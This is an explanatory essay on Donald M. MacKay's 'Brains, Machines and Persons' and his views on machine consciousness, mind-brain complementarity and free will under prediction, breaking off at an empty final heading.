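# Donald M. MacKay's "Brains, Machines and Persons" (1980) on whether machines could be persons

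## The book and its two accounts of a person

*Brains, Machines and Persons* (1980) is a short book by Donald M. MacKay (1922–1987), a British physicist who became a brain scientist and was a committed Christian. MacKay considers whether an engineer could build a conscious computer, whether a human being is merely a complicated machine, and whether people remain responsible for their actions if a scientist can explain those actions mechanically. He concludes that the computers of his day were not conscious, that nobody has ruled out an artificial person, and that people would still be responsible for their actions if their brains were mechanical.

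The book grew out of the Henry Drummond lectures, which MacKay gave at the University of Stirling in 1975. He wrote the 114-page book for general readers, Christian or not. Much of it surveys brain physiology, computer science and artificial intelligence as they stood around 1980. MacKay's later paper, *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (1985), covers the same ground more briefly and cites the book. This account is based on that paper, reviews of the book and later studies of MacKay's thought.

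MacKay's interest in the brain grew out of his work in electronics. During the Second World War he joined an Admiralty radar group. According to *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)* (Haas, 1992), he worked there on artificial sense organs for naval guns. These were circuits that model the outside world to steer something towards a goal. Later in the 1940s, while he was writing his doctorate in London, people were calling the first digital computers "electronic brains". MacKay worked on analogue machines, which compute by letting one physical quantity stand in for another. He was sure that the brain was not a digital computer, and he doubted that it was an analogue one in the usual sense. He spent the rest of his career trying to find out what kind of system it was, from 1960 at Keele University, where he built up a department that brought together physiologists, psychologists, physicists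 and engineers.

MacKay was content to treat the brain as a mechanism, and his religious history helps to explain why he thought this harmless. Coghill (2023), in *Behind the eye*, reports that MacKay lost patience with Christianity as a student because its defenders kept looking for the limits of science. He returned to the Reformed faith of his childhood, but all his life he disliked arguments that find room for God in whatever scientists have yet to explain. He would therefore have had no use for an account of persons that depended on a gap in brain science.

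### I-story and brain-story

MacKay uses "person" to mean a centre of awareness, someone who has experiences and can enter into dialogue with others. Each person has what MacKay calls an I-story, a running account of facts known in experience, such as "I see a sheet of paper" or "I feel sorry for Joe". He pictures it as a very long column of statements on a blackboard, each recording a fact that the person would be lying to deny. Feelings that nobody can put into words are also facts, even if the column records them badly.

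Brain scientists tell a different story about the same person, in terms of nerve cells and signals. This is the brain-story, or O-story, where O stands for "outside" or "observer". They assume that every fact in the I-story has some correlate in the brain-story, though MacKay stresses that this is only a working assumption. The match need not be one to one, since several patterns of neural activity might go with exactly the same experience of seeing the paper. But if someone does see the paper, something must be true of their nervous system that would otherwise be false.

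MacKay holds that brain activity embodies experience, and that the two are not separate things acting on each other. It follows that we should say that people think, not that brains do, because "thinking" is a word from the I-story.

His usual illustration was an electric sign that spells out a message in light bulbs. An engineer can describe every bulb, wire and current without mentioning the message, and a passer-by can report the message without mentioning the bulbs. Both descriptions are correct, and the message is not an extra component that the engineer left out. The two descriptions depend on each other, but Coghill explains that they do so unequally. The message can't change unless the bulbs do, but a few bulbs can fail without changing the message. MacKay concluded that message and hardware belong to different levels of a hierarchy, and he thought the same of a person's experience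 and the brain that embodies it.

MacKay (1974), in *"Complementarity" in Scientific and Theological Thinking*, suggests that the engineer and the passer-by could tell they were describing the same thing without needing a third, neutral description. If the sign were flashing, they could call out to each other, "There it is", "Now it's gone", until neither had any reasonable doubt.

MacKay called such accounts complementary descriptions, a term for which he had set conditions in 1958. The accounts must refer to the same situation. Each can be exhaustive, in the sense that removing everything it lists would leave nothing. They must still contain different claims, and must do so because the concepts of one account presuppose a standpoint that excludes the concepts of the other. MacKay's example is a computer solving an equation. A mathematician explains everything the machine does by the equation,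 and an engineer explains it all by the currents in the transistors. One person may well know both explanations. They exclude each other only as schemes of explanation, because the engineer's chain of causes has no gap for an equation to fill.

This does not mean that every reading of an object is valid. Someone who takes the buzzing of a fly for Morse code has made a mistake, not discovered a further aspect of the fly. For MacKay, only experience can show whether a standpoint is valid.

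### The brain in the container

MacKay thought embodiment was mysterious, though the sign makes it look otherwise. To show how strange it is, he used a thought experiment that goes back to lectures he gave at Balliol College, Oxford, in 1975, the year of the Stirling lectures. In it, a surgeon has removed your brain and keeps it alive in a portable container, with a long cord that maintains all its connections to your body. The signals arrive without delay or interference, so your experience goes on more or less as before.

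Now someone puts the container in front of you, among other objects that may include other people's brains. You may investigate any of them with probes, electrical stimulators and instruments. When you prod anything else in the physical universe, you watch the results on a dial, but when you prod your own brain, you see flashes of light, feel sick or elated, or find yourself thinking strange thoughts.

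The cord connecting the brain to your body might explain this, so MacKay imagines blocking the relevant nerve connections and leaving only the blood supply. If the brain scientists' working assumption is right, a current applied to the same spot will still give you the same flashes, provided it sets off the same pattern of activity. Your thoughts will also continue to show up as changes in that one small mass of tissue.

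MacKay concludes that it makes sense to ask where in the brain the direct correlate of experience lies, because the probing gives the question a practical meaning. He suggests that it lies at the level of organisation at which the brain sets and evaluates its goals. But he also concludes that no conceivable advance in brain science could explain why this particular handful of matter, out of everything in the universe, has such a connection with your experience. Neuroscientists can explain how connections between cells strengthen when both are active, which may be how memory works, but they cannot explain on that basis why the brain has this link with experience and the heart does not. MacKay calls the link an "ontological mystery", meaning a brute fact about what exists, and thinks that people must learn to live with it.

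The thought experiment works out what follows from the working assumption, so it is not evidence that the assumption is true. It also does not refute the belief in a separate mind. Someone who holds that belief can accept every step and add that the stimulated tissue then acts on the mind, so MacKay needed a different argument against that view.

### Interactionism, identity and "nothing buttery"

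The neurophysiologist John Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper believed in a separate mind. On their view, interactionism, mind and brain influence each other, and Eccles supposed that some special region of the brain must be equipped for this. According to Coghill, MacKay considered interactionism coherent but unnecessary. His objection was that nobody had found a part of the human brain that works on different physiological principles from the rest, or from the brains of lower animals. That is a fair reason for doing without interactionism, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

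On the other side was the mind-brain identity theory, which philosophers developed in the 1950s. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, finds that MacKay had published a view similar in many ways before U. T. Place launched the theory in 1956. Place argued that "consciousness is a brain process" might be true in the way that "lightning is a motion of electric charges" is true. The two expressions differ in meaning but refer to a single event. MacKay could agree with much of this, since complementary descriptions also share a subject.

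MacKay disagreed with the stronger version of the identity theory that J. J. C. Smart put forward in 1959. Smart held that a human being is a vast arrangement of physical particles, with no sensations over and above it, and that someone who reports a pain is not reporting anything irreducibly mental. MacKay did not answer the identity theorists directly at the time, but his account of exhaustive descriptions blocks Smart's inference. Even if an engineer describes every event in a telegraph signal, a description of what the signal means is still needed.

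MacKay used the term "nothing buttery" for the mistake of declaring that a thing is nothing but its parts. In an interview, Christianity Today's *The Two Faiths Tied Together*, he compared it to proving that the writing on a blackboard is only chalk and then telling people that it had no meaning. He had already expressed the idea in a 1951 paper, which Norman discusses at length, by describing a man who searches for triangularity among the individual dots of a triangular pattern. MacKay aimed the comparison both at mechanists who take the brain apart and announce that they have found no soul, and at dualists who expect to find the soul in some organ.

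### The objection to complementary descriptions

Critics doubted that the term "complementary" explained anything. The philosopher Peter Alexander complained in 1956 that its advocates had not given precise enough criteria, and MacKay supplied at least some two years later. Bedau (1974) raised a more damaging objection in *Complementarity and the Relation Between Science and Religion*. The physicist Niels Bohr had introduced complementarity into quantum mechanics to deal with a real paradox, that light and matter behave as waves in some experiments and as particles in others. He removed the paradox by tying each description to its own experimental arrangement, and the two arrangements could not be set up together. Bedau argued that anyone who borrows the word must identify a comparable paradox and something that plays the same role as the experiments.

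He thought the paradox of mind and body "somewhat contrived for the occasion" and the use of complementarity there "arguably unmotivated". On science and religion, his main subject, he argued that the claim of complementarity is implausible if the likeness to physics is strict, and either implausible or trivial if it is loose. A floor plan and an elevation of the same building look completely different, but this puzzles no one.

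MacKay rejected this in a paper for the same 1969 conference, arguing that complementarity is a relation in logic, of which Bohr's case is one instance. It is already present in the mathematics of waves. A sound confined to a single instant has no definite frequency, and a tone with an exact frequency has no definite moment. On the usual measure, the product of the two imprecisions, Δν · Δt, cannot fall below 1/4π. Physics enters only with the discovery that a particle's energy is proportional to a frequency, E = hν, which makes the corresponding limit for energy and time h/4π. As for triviality, MacKay insisted that whoever calls two accounts complementary must say how their standpoints differ, and that whoever calls them contradictory must show that they do not.

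Bedau knew the argument and suspected that MacKay had invented a new concept under an old name. He may have, but the concept still serves its modest purpose well, which is to stop people from inferring that the I-story is false or redundant because the brain-story is complete. The sign is less helpful as a guide beyond that. Anyone who learns the alphabet can read the message off the bulbs, so the same onlooker can give both descriptions, but only one person has the experience that the I-story reports. MacKay's definition does not explain this difference, and in his remarks on the brain in the container he effectively concedes that brain science will not explain it either.

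Coghill points out a similarity to supervenience, an idea that the American philosopher Donald Davidson had applied to the mind in 1970. Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another if two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The message supervenes on the bulbs in this sense. Coghill finds it curious that nobody raised the comparison in the discussion after MacKay's Gifford lectures at Glasgow in 1986, and thinks it deserves fuller study. Supervenience captures the one-way dependence but not MacKay's further claim about standpoints, which he needed for his argument about responsibility. By 1986 MacKay had replaced the word "complementarity" with "comprehensive realism". Coghill suggests he may have done so because of the confusion with quantum mechanics.

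### Reception

A bibliography of MacKay's work at the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science, lists eleven reviews of the book from 1981 to 1983. One appeared in *Nature* and the rest in theological or Christian periodicals. David Saunders, a zoologist at Howard University, reviewed it in the American Scientific Affiliation's *Book Reviews for June 1982* (1982). He thought its logical rigour should satisfy both Christians and non-Christians, and that its scientific surveys, though less detailed than a textbook's, gave outsiders the essential concepts. He found the argument for responsibility clearer to laymen than in MacKay's earlier works. Saunders recommended the book as a defence of Christian belief and did not object to any of its arguments.

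Haas (1983) examined the underlying idea of complementarity more closely in *Complementarity and Christian Thought*. He judged MacKay's logical version more effective than Bohr's for relating scientific and biblical statements about particular events, but thought that substantial questions remained. Few people have taken up those questions, and Coghill, writing 36 years after MacKay's death, found that very little had been done to develop his ideas.

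## Could a machine think or be conscious?

MacKay's rule that it is people who think, not their brains, also applies to computers. In his view, "this computer thinks" is mistaken in the same way as "my brain thinks". He also used the rule against people who wanted to rule out machine minds, even though it seems to support their position.

In *From Mechanism to Mind*, a lecture given the previous November, MacKay (1953) discussed a joke of the time, that a mass of wireless valves could never fall in love. (Valves were the glass tubes used as switches in early computers.) He replied that a mass of nerve cells has never fallen in love either. He argued that people fall in love, and that anyone who asserts or denies it of their nerve cells has misunderstood the words. We should compare a box of valves with what a surgeon sees on the operating table, and a human personality with the personality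 we meet when we deal with the machine. MacKay admitted that this takes some mental discipline, and suggested imagining the machine as a correspondent, or "decently clothed in some fashion".

In 1962 MacKay put the point in a table, which Norman reproduces. The natural half has one column for the person, who thinks, hopes and fears, and a second for the brain and body, which carry signals and organise behaviour. In the artificial half, wires and valves fill the second column in the same way, but the first contains only question marks. MacKay's short answer to anyone who announced that machines can think was "you are talking nonsense". But he allowed that a sensible engineer could accept the correction and ask the better question of whether someone could build a system that embodies a thinker, as a brain does. The proper use of the word "think" does not settle that question.

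Believers in machine minds can also accept this correction without changing their view much. When people say that a computer thinks, they usually mean whatever answers them, which MacKay represents with question marks, and rarely the computer's circuits.

### Macbeth, Bloggs and Joe

MacKay's case against the computers of his day rests on a comparison with actors. He distinguishes a person, who is a centre of awareness, from a personality, which is a pattern of character that shows in behaviour. When an actor called Bill Bloggs plays Macbeth, the audience sees and hears a personality quite unlike Bloggs's. But Bloggs is the only person on the stage, because Macbeth isn't aware of anything.

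An actor has lines to recite, so MacKay adds a harder case in which Bloggs is a secret agent. Bloggs hates classical music and capitalists and has a thriving family, but his cover identity, Joe, is a conservative bachelor who loves the classics. We can meet Joe, talk to him about anything and form an impression of him, because Bloggs can improvise in character. We may well be fooled, but it would still be absurd to count Joe as a person in addition to Bloggs.

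Bloggs, a human being, acts the part of Joe by following strict rules, and in a typical artificial intelligence program rules dictate everything. MacKay argues that if it is irrational to count Joe as another person when a human being acts him, it is no more rational to do so when a machine acts him. The program does display a personality, but MacKay sees no rational grounds for concluding that the personality belongs to anyone.

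MacKay was arguing against the mathematician Alan Turing, whom he knew from the Ratio Club, a small discussion group of scientists. Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people who exchanged messages with it could not tell it from a human being. MacKay replied that a satisfactory exchange of messages no more proves that an artificial person is real than a visit to the toy shop at Christmas proves that Santa Claus is real. Norman takes Turing to have meant that whatever behaves like a mind is a mind, and on that reading MacKay's reply succeeds. Other scholars doubt that Turing was a behaviourist of this kind. If Turing was only proposing a test of intelligence, he could have agreed with MacKay that passing it does not prove that a machine is a person.

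The comparison with actors proves less than MacKay needed. In both of his human cases, somebody is playing the part. Anyone who talks to Joe is talking to a conscious being and is wrong only about who it is, and the Santa in the toy shop has a man inside the costume. The comparison shows that we can't infer from the character a machine displays that a person with that character exists, but it doesn't rule out that some other conscious being is there.

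MacKay could have closed the gap by giving Bloggs's role to the programmer. He had come close to this in two BBC radio talks in June 1950. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, quotes him as saying that a computer's opinions "are not its own" and that it pursues the purposes its designer has specified. On this view, the intelligence we meet in the program is real but belongs to the programmer, just as Joe's quick wit belongs to Bloggs. This fits a program whose author has worked out every reply in advance, but it fits less well with programs such as HACKER, which already existed when MacKay published the comparison with actors in 1985. Clarke (1982), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten Genuine Faith?*, describes how HACKER rewrote its own instructions when it failed at a task and then tried again.

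It is also doubtful that Bloggs works by strict rules, since a good agent uses his judgement about what Joe would say. So the argument depends less on the acting than on the claim that a system which only follows rules gives us no reason to think it conscious. This claim helps MacKay because it concerns how a machine works, not how it behaves. He had warned in 1952 that anyone who framed a test to exclude machines might "by the same stroke" deprive himself of consciousness in everyone else's eyes. A test of how a machine works avoids this danger if human brains do something other than follow rules, as MacKay believed they do.

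### Rules and experiments

According to MacKay, people wrongly assume that any machine is equivalent to a set of rules for its behaviour. When a machine could proceed in more than one way, it can select one by following a stored rule, as a digital computer does, or by physical experiment, which means letting some physical process run and using the result.

His example is the slide rule, a calculating instrument with two scales that slide past each other. The maker places each number at a distance from the start that is proportional to its logarithm, the power of 10 that equals it. On a scale 10 centimetres long, running from 1 to 10, the 2 is 3.01 centimetres along and the 3 is 4.77 centimetres along. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides the 1 of the upper scale to the 2 of the lower one and looks beneath the upper 3. That point is 7.78 centimetres along the lower scale, where the maker has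 put the 6:

log 2 + log 3 = 0.301 + 0.477 = 0.778 = log 6

MacKay described the multiplication table as implicit in the structure of the slide rule. The user finds that 2 × 3 = 6 by laying two lengths end to end, although nobody has stored that fact in the instrument. MacKay thought that much of our "tacit knowledge", the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what we know but can't put into words, might be implicit in the structure of the brain in the same way.

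MacKay had physiological reasons for comparing the brain with such an instrument. A nerve cell's probability of firing varies continuously, whereas an element of a digital computer responds to yes-or-no instructions. That probability depends on the exact timing and layout of hundreds or even thousands of incoming signals, and chemicals in the blood can alter it. MacKay saw what happens next as the outcome of a physical tug-of-war, and he held that no finite set of rules is completely equivalent to such an experiment.

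The slide rule is an awkward example for that last claim, since the ordinary rules of multiplication predict its answers more accurately than anyone can read them off the scale. The rules leave out only errors, such as those from a warped scale or an unsteady hand. Clarke points out that a digital computer can simulate any process someone can specify as a series of logical steps. It could therefore imitate a nerve cell as closely as scientists could describe one. MacKay's distinction would affect behaviour only if the small remaining difference between the imitation and the cell did, and he did not show that it does.

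### Any test that anyone can specify

MacKay had been working on this idea since 1950. In the first of his radio talks, he said it was not difficult to design a digital computer that "appears to think". In the second, he described a different kind of machine, with electrical gates that open only when a signal exceeds a threshold. The threshold fluctuates at random, so the designer controls how likely a gate is to open but not whether it opens on a given occasion. Jones likens this machine to today's artificial neural networks, except that MacKay wanted to build the randomness into the hardware, whereas engineers now put it in the program.

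That November he presented the idea to philosophers. In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, he suggested that a machine of this kind might in principle "parallel all describable forms of human behaviour". The full paper, published in 1951, starts from devices as simple as a thermostat. As Norman explains, a thermostat pursues a goal because one part measures the temperature and another switches the heater to return the room to the chosen level. If the designer adds a random element, a goal-seeking machine can also behave in ways that look spontaneous. MacKay thought that a more elaborate version could find regularities in what it sensed, name them and form hypotheses. Its choices would be reasonable on average, but nobody could predict them individually.

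MacKay went on to claim that a suitable mechanism could meet any test of mindlike behaviour that anyone can specify, because an exact specification of the test also specifies a mechanism that would pass it. If a critic can say exactly what no machine will ever do, an engineer can use that description as a design brief, and a critic who can't say exactly hasn't identified a limit.

Two commentators on the 1952 lecture were unimpressed. H. Martyn Cundy thought the claim self-evident, since an engineer could record a person's life and play it back. MacKay answered that behaviour includes dialogue, and a recording would answer a past question instead of the one Cundy had just asked. Oliver Barclay objected that such machines reproduce only the logical side of each mental activity, which is often so small that nobody would recognise the result. MacKay replied that a machine could also produce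 new hypotheses and spontaneous innovations, and that observable evidence can't compel us to credit another human being with free will either.

MacKay admitted that we may never understand human personality well enough to specify everything that an artificial one lacks, but the obstacle would then lie in our knowledge of psychology rather than in our engineering.

The claim is too strong as a general principle. Turing had proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, even though that task is precisely defined. MacKay believed that machines which also experiment could escape the limits of purely digital ones, but a slide rule doesn't show how they would do this task. The exception barely weakens his argument about people, since nobody has shown that humans can do it either.

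The more serious difficulty is that rule-following machines turned out to be more capable than MacKay expected. Coghill, who worked in artificial intelligence, says that MacKay preferred analogue machines partly because he doubted that rule-based digital systems could cope with the uncertainty of real-world reasoning. By 1986, when MacKay was still defending this view in his Gifford lectures, programmers were already building uncertainty into expert systems, which drew conclusions from a specialist's knowledge in fields such as medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting. A rule can specify how probable a symptom makes a disease, rather than treating the symptom as proof.

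MacKay also used the distinction between following rules and experimenting to deny that rule-followers are persons, but he never explained why experimenting should bring a machine any closer to awareness. A slide rule works by experiment, and nobody thinks it is conscious. At most, he could say that brains are the only things we know to embody conscious people, and that a machine that works by experiment is more like a brain in that respect.

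One of MacKay's own designs makes the distinction hard to apply. In the 1952 lecture he imagined a printing machine with 5,000 keys, one for each word in its vocabulary. At first it would punch keys at random. The designer would then weight the chances of each word according to the words before it, so that after "eaten my" the machine would be more likely to punch words for food. Supplying all these weights by hand would take an enormous amount of work, but MacKay thought the machine could learn them itself. Someone could sit beside it and correct it as they would a child, or it could extract its own corrections from a large enough supply of English text.

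Applying MacKay's arguments to today's language models is guesswork, but like his printing machine, they choose each word, or piece of a word, by its probability given what came before. They have learned these probabilities from enormous quantities of text. Nobody has written their replies in advance, so the programmer is hardly the Bloggs behind the character a user meets. Yet a trained model normally runs on digital hardware, which computes the probabilities by fixed arithmetic and typically makes the final choice using a number from another program. On MacKay's definition this is still rule-following, because the learning shaped the rules and did not replace them with a physical experiment. His role-playing argument would therefore apply, and the sound part of it fits rather well. One model can play many characters on request, so none of them is good evidence of a person with that character.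 But language models hold long conversations on human topics without the kind of physical experiment he had in mind, so a machine evidently doesn't need one to talk like a person.

### Beloff's objection

MacKay accepted that even a machine that passed every test might not be conscious. John Beloff, a psychologist at Edinburgh who believed that the mind was separate from the body, thought MacKay had conceded far too little. The two argued about it in *Brain and Mind* (1965), a collection of papers with replies. E. A. R., who reviewed the book, thought their exchange was the liveliest in it and that Beloff's criticisms ranged "from the cautious to the devastating".

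Beloff argued against machine minds in a later essay, which does not mention MacKay. He said we must not confuse what a thing does with what it is. He imagined a computer that goes on printing out information after a catastrophe has killed everyone who could use it. Nothing would really be happening except electrical impulses passing through its circuits. In his view, a program is a program only for a possible user, whereas a person's experiences exist for that person whether or not they are of use to anyone else. Beloff granted that nobody can prove a machine is not conscious. But since physics explains everything the machine does, he thought it "entirely gratuitous and fanciful" to add consciousness to the explanation.

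MacKay could accept the distinction between doing and being, which resembles his own between a personality and a person, but he could not accept the last step. If a complete physical explanation is a reason to deny consciousness to a machine, it is also a reason to deny consciousness to a human being once scientists have fully explained that person's brain. Beloff anticipated this objection. He answered that each of us knows from our own case that human thinking is conscious, and that other people are so like us that we have no reason to doubt theirs is too.

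That is a fair reason for being more confident about people than about machines. But anyone who gives it accepts that something can be conscious and also have a complete physical explanation, so the fact that physics explains the machine is not evidence either way. Beloff also based his conclusion on the claim that an artificial brain would have no link with a non-physical mind, which will persuade only those who already share his interactionism.

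### The self-supervisory system

If we can't settle the question from behaviour or physics, it would help to know which feature of the human brain goes with consciousness. MacKay looked for it in the brain's overall organisation because he had found nothing special in its cells. He started with the minimum a system would need to act intelligently and purposefully.

At the lower level, an organising system chooses between courses of action and adjusts them in response to sensory information. A supervisory system above it selects the goals and decides which takes priority when they conflict. In a heated house, the organising system would switch the heater on and off, while the supervisory system would choose the temperature after weighing comfort against the fuel bill. MacKay thought a system with these two levels could show the kind of behaviour we accept as evidence of consciousness in animals.

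The supervisory level might also represent itself and evaluate its own way of evaluating. In the house example, it would detect that it always puts comfort first and evaluate whether it should. MacKay calls such a system self-supervisory. He thought its behaviour could show many of the features we take as evidence of self-consciousness.

He suggested that humans may well need this system to be working to have any conscious experience. His evidence was that damage to small parts of the deep central brain can make a patient unconscious, even though the rest of the brain can still coordinate complicated movements with the senses. Yet surgeons can remove large areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the patient stays conscious, losing only the senses or movements that those areas served.

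This shows that some parts of the brain matter much more to consciousness than others. It is weaker evidence that those parts do the supervising. A house goes dark when someone takes out the main fuse, but the fuse does not produce the light. The deep structures might likewise keep the rest of the brain awake without setting any goals.

MacKay suggested that people may need a working self-supervisory system to be conscious, but he said it does not follow that anything with such a system is conscious, just as a fire needs oxygen but oxygen alone does not make a fire. An engineer who built all the levels of such a system would have copied the most promising feature of the human brain, but still would not know whether the machine was conscious.

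MacKay also did not think that being artificial would disqualify a machine. He didn't mind if the engineer had followed rules in building it, because genes program the growth of human bodies, which embody conscious people. He cared whether the finished system ran wholly on rules.

In 1952 MacKay used the Scottish court verdict "not proven" to answer whether an artificial personality could ever be fully human. In 1962 he argued that no kind of evidence could logically convince a sceptic, whose problem was "not a failure of evidence, but a failure of nerve". By 1985 he attributed the lack of an answer to "our present state of ignorance". He dismissed the claims people made for the robots of the time as nonsense, but he considered it "a genuinely open question" whether an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person, because he saw no technical reason to assert or deny it.

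## Responsibility in a mechanical brain

If a human brain is a mechanism, a scientist who knew enough about it could predict its owner's choices. Blaming people for their choices may then seem unfair, since those choices were physically determined before they made them. According to Saunders's review for the American Scientific Affiliation, MacKay's book answers this worry with an argument from his earlier works that he called logical indeterminacy.

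MacKay set out the argument in the journal *Mind* in 1960. He was attacking what he called the "stock argument" against free will, which Norman lays out in four steps. Physical laws fix everything my brain does. My decisions can be inferred from what my brain does. A fully informed observer could therefore know my choice with certainty before I made it. So my impression of freedom is an illusion that I have only because I don't know the true state of affairs.

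Most defenders of free will reject one of the first two claims. MacKay doubted that anyone would ever predict a brain with more than statistical accuracy, but he accepted both claims for the sake of argument and denied that the conclusion follows.

### The brain scanner

The idea came from a puzzle that MacKay put to the Ratio Club in about 1952. He imagined a "cerebroscope", an instrument that displays what is going on in any part of a living brain. Suppose a woman uses it to watch her own visual system. Seeing the display changes her visual system, which changes the display again, like the feedback when a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker. She could avoid this by having the instrument report in words, unless it reports her beliefs. Once she believes the report, it has to add that she believes it, and then that she believes that she believes it, without end.

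In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk to a Christian audience, MacKay (1960) explained why beliefs are special. If a scientist shows you a description of the part of your brain that controls your metabolism, you can believe it without changing what it describes. If the description concerns your breathing, reading it may excite you and make you breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for that. Suppose you would take 12 breaths a minute if left alone, and that reading a prediction raises your rate by a quarter of the number predicted. A prediction of 12 then produces 15 breaths and a prediction of 15 produces 15.75, but a prediction of 16 produces 16, so the scientist should write down 16.

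MacKay told his audience that the scientist could not allow in advance for the description's effect on the part of the brain that takes it in, because that part would already have to be in the state the description was going to produce. A later version of his argument did not depend on this claim.

### Tea or coffee

The later version comes from MacKay's 1982 book *Science and the Quest for Meaning*, in which he mentions *Brains, Machines and Persons* as a place where he had already proved the point. Dubuc (1985), in *Re: mind vs. brain*, a message to an early internet discussion group, quotes the passage at length. Applied to a man called Ben and a complete description, D, of his brain in the immediate future, the argument goes like this:

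1. Brain activity embodies Ben's beliefs, so he cannot come to believe anything new unless his brain changes.
2. A complete description of his brain therefore covers whether he believes that very description.
3. Suppose D is true as long as Ben does not believe it. If he came to believe it, his brain would no longer match it, so he would be wrong to believe it.
4. Suppose instead that a scientist adjusts D so that it will be true once Ben believes it. Its truth then depends on his believing it. If he rejected it, it would be false, so he would not be wrong to reject it.
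5. Either way, D is not something that Ben would be right to believe and wrong to reject. Onlookers who keep it from him may still be right to accept it.

Suppose the scientist, whom Norman calls Anna, is watching Ben in a café at 11 o'clock, a minute before he orders. She calculates from the present state of his brain, S, that he will order tea, and she writes a full description, D, of the state his brain will be in at 11.01. In that state, Ben has never heard of D. If she keeps D to herself, he orders tea and she is right in every detail. If she shows it to him and he believes it, his brain at 11.01 embodies a belief that D leaves out, so D is false. Ben may also dislike being predictable and order coffee instead, but D is false even if he orders tea.

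Anna can try to allow for this. Let f(S, D) stand for the state that Ben's brain will reach if it starts in S and he accepts D. She needs a description that satisfies

D = description of f(S, D)

Mathematicians call a solution to such an equation a fixed point, because what comes out is the same as what went in, as with the prediction of 16 breaths. Some equations may not have one. If reading "tea" makes Ben order coffee and reading "coffee" makes him order tea, Anna can't show him any correct prediction of his order. But if reading about coffee makes him want one, Anna may be able to write a description, D*, in which Ben accepts D* and orders coffee. D* is true if he accepts it but false if he rejects it, because it describes him as accepting it.

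| | If Ben believes it | If Ben does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| D, for a Ben who never hears of it | False | True |
| D*, adjusted for his believing it | True | False |
| A description that would bind him | True | True |

Major C. W. Hume raised the contrary case after MacKay's 1960 talk. A scientist might calculate that telling a man he will choose porridge will make him choose prunes "out of cussedness". The scientist could then write down "prunes" and tell him "porridge". MacKay replied that this scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he heard. If the scientist told him the written prediction instead, that prediction would no longer be valid.

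MacKay held that such a prediction lacks an "unconditional claim to your assent". In *MacKay vs. Cramer* (1986), a reply to a critic, he explained that it makes no difference whether anyone will ever show you the prediction. His argument depends on whether a complete prediction exists that you would be correct to believe, and in error to disbelieve, if you knew it. Since none does, MacKay held that Ben should instead believe that he has a decision to make, that it will not happen unless he makes it, and that he will be responsible for it.

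### Chance, ignorance and compatibilism

On MacKay's view, Ben is free even though Anna predicts him perfectly in the café. Some readers nevertheless took MacKay to mean that people are free because nobody can predict them. He had touched on unpredictability in 1951, but two years later he regretted the emphasis because he thought other tests of responsibility were more important. In 1972, one critic, J. McDermott, summed up the theory in the title "I'm free because I know that I don't yet know what I am going to do?" Norman corrects this summary, saying that on MacKay's view Ben is free because he knows that he has not yet decided.

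MacKay also refused to base freedom on quantum physics, which allows some events to happen by chance. He accepted that chance might affect brain cells significantly, but he called arguments for freedom on this basis "misguided and immoral", because they depended on science never closing a gap and would deny people responsibility for choices they have a right to claim as their own. He had written in 1954 that "the more physically reliable my brain is, the less excuse I have". Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, agrees that chance does not help, comparing a quantum event in the brain to a tiny random number generator, which would diminish a person's responsibility.

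This makes him a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be free even if physical laws determine everything they do. But Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, points out that most compatibilists do not think freedom requires more than one possible future. Fink defends such a view, on which Ben orders freely if the order results from his own deliberation, without coercion. MacKay went further than Fink by claiming that Ben's future was open from Ben's standpoint, and that Ben was not mistaken to think so.

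In a discussion published in 1964, someone compared this to the ancient Stoic view that a falling stone, if it could think, would believe it was falling of its own free will. MacKay replied that he wanted to deny exactly this. The stone would be mistaken, since it will fall whatever it believes. In MacKay's view Ben is not mistaken, because the truth of any complete account of his next minute depends on what Ben believes.

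### Is the prediction true for everyone?

C. J. F. Williams replied to the *Mind* paper in the journal *Analysis* nine months later. He agreed that Ben could not rightly believe Anna's prediction, but denied that this made it any less true. For example, Ben can't consistently accept the statement "Ben is mistaken in thinking that today is Tuesday" while he thinks it is Tuesday, but if the statement is true for anybody, it is true for everybody.

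MacKay answered in 1961 that he accepted the principle and was relying on its converse, that a statement demonstrably untrue for one person cannot be true for everybody. He also distinguished the two cases, because a man who has the wrong day can look back and admit his error, but Ben made no error in failing to believe Anna's prediction. Williams replied that MacKay was confusing logic with causation. He argued that Ben would be wrong to believe the prediction only because Anna's data included his ignorance of it. If she were an infallible astrologer who predicted his choice from the stars instead of his brain, she could tell him the prediction without changing the data behind it.

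Williams had the stronger argument. Anna's prediction is true for Ben, although it would become untrue if he believed it. Suppose Ben's friends are planning a surprise party. The statement "Ben has no idea about the party" is true, and although finding out would make it false, until then there is something he doesn't know. In the same way, he doesn't know what Anna has written. MacKay denied this, arguing that no evidence for the prediction exists for Ben, but he had shown only that Ben couldn't receive the evidence without invalidating it.

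Norman defends MacKay by arguing that Williams assumes the point in dispute, that statements about a person's future choices are already true or false. But MacKay had granted that physical laws fix what Ben will do if Anna keeps quiet, so he could hardly add that there is no truth yet about what Ben will do.

In 1971 the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins offered MacKay a friendly amendment, which was to make the prediction conditional: "If Ben does not hear of this, he will order tea." Everyone, including Ben, can accept that, so we no longer have to say that the prediction is true for Anna and not for Ben. MacKay objected that this hides the difference between their situations. Anna has an unconditional prediction that every detached onlooker ought to believe. However many conditions she adds for Ben's benefit, she cannot settle in advance whether he should believe that he will order tea, because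 he settles it himself by making up his mind.

Both were partly right. Watkins showed that we can describe the whole situation without giving up the ordinary idea of truth, and Fink finds his reconstruction convincing. But the amended prediction is no use to Ben as a forecast, because it applies only if he hasn't heard of it. Once he reads it, that condition fails and he still has to choose a drink.

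### Could Ben reject it?

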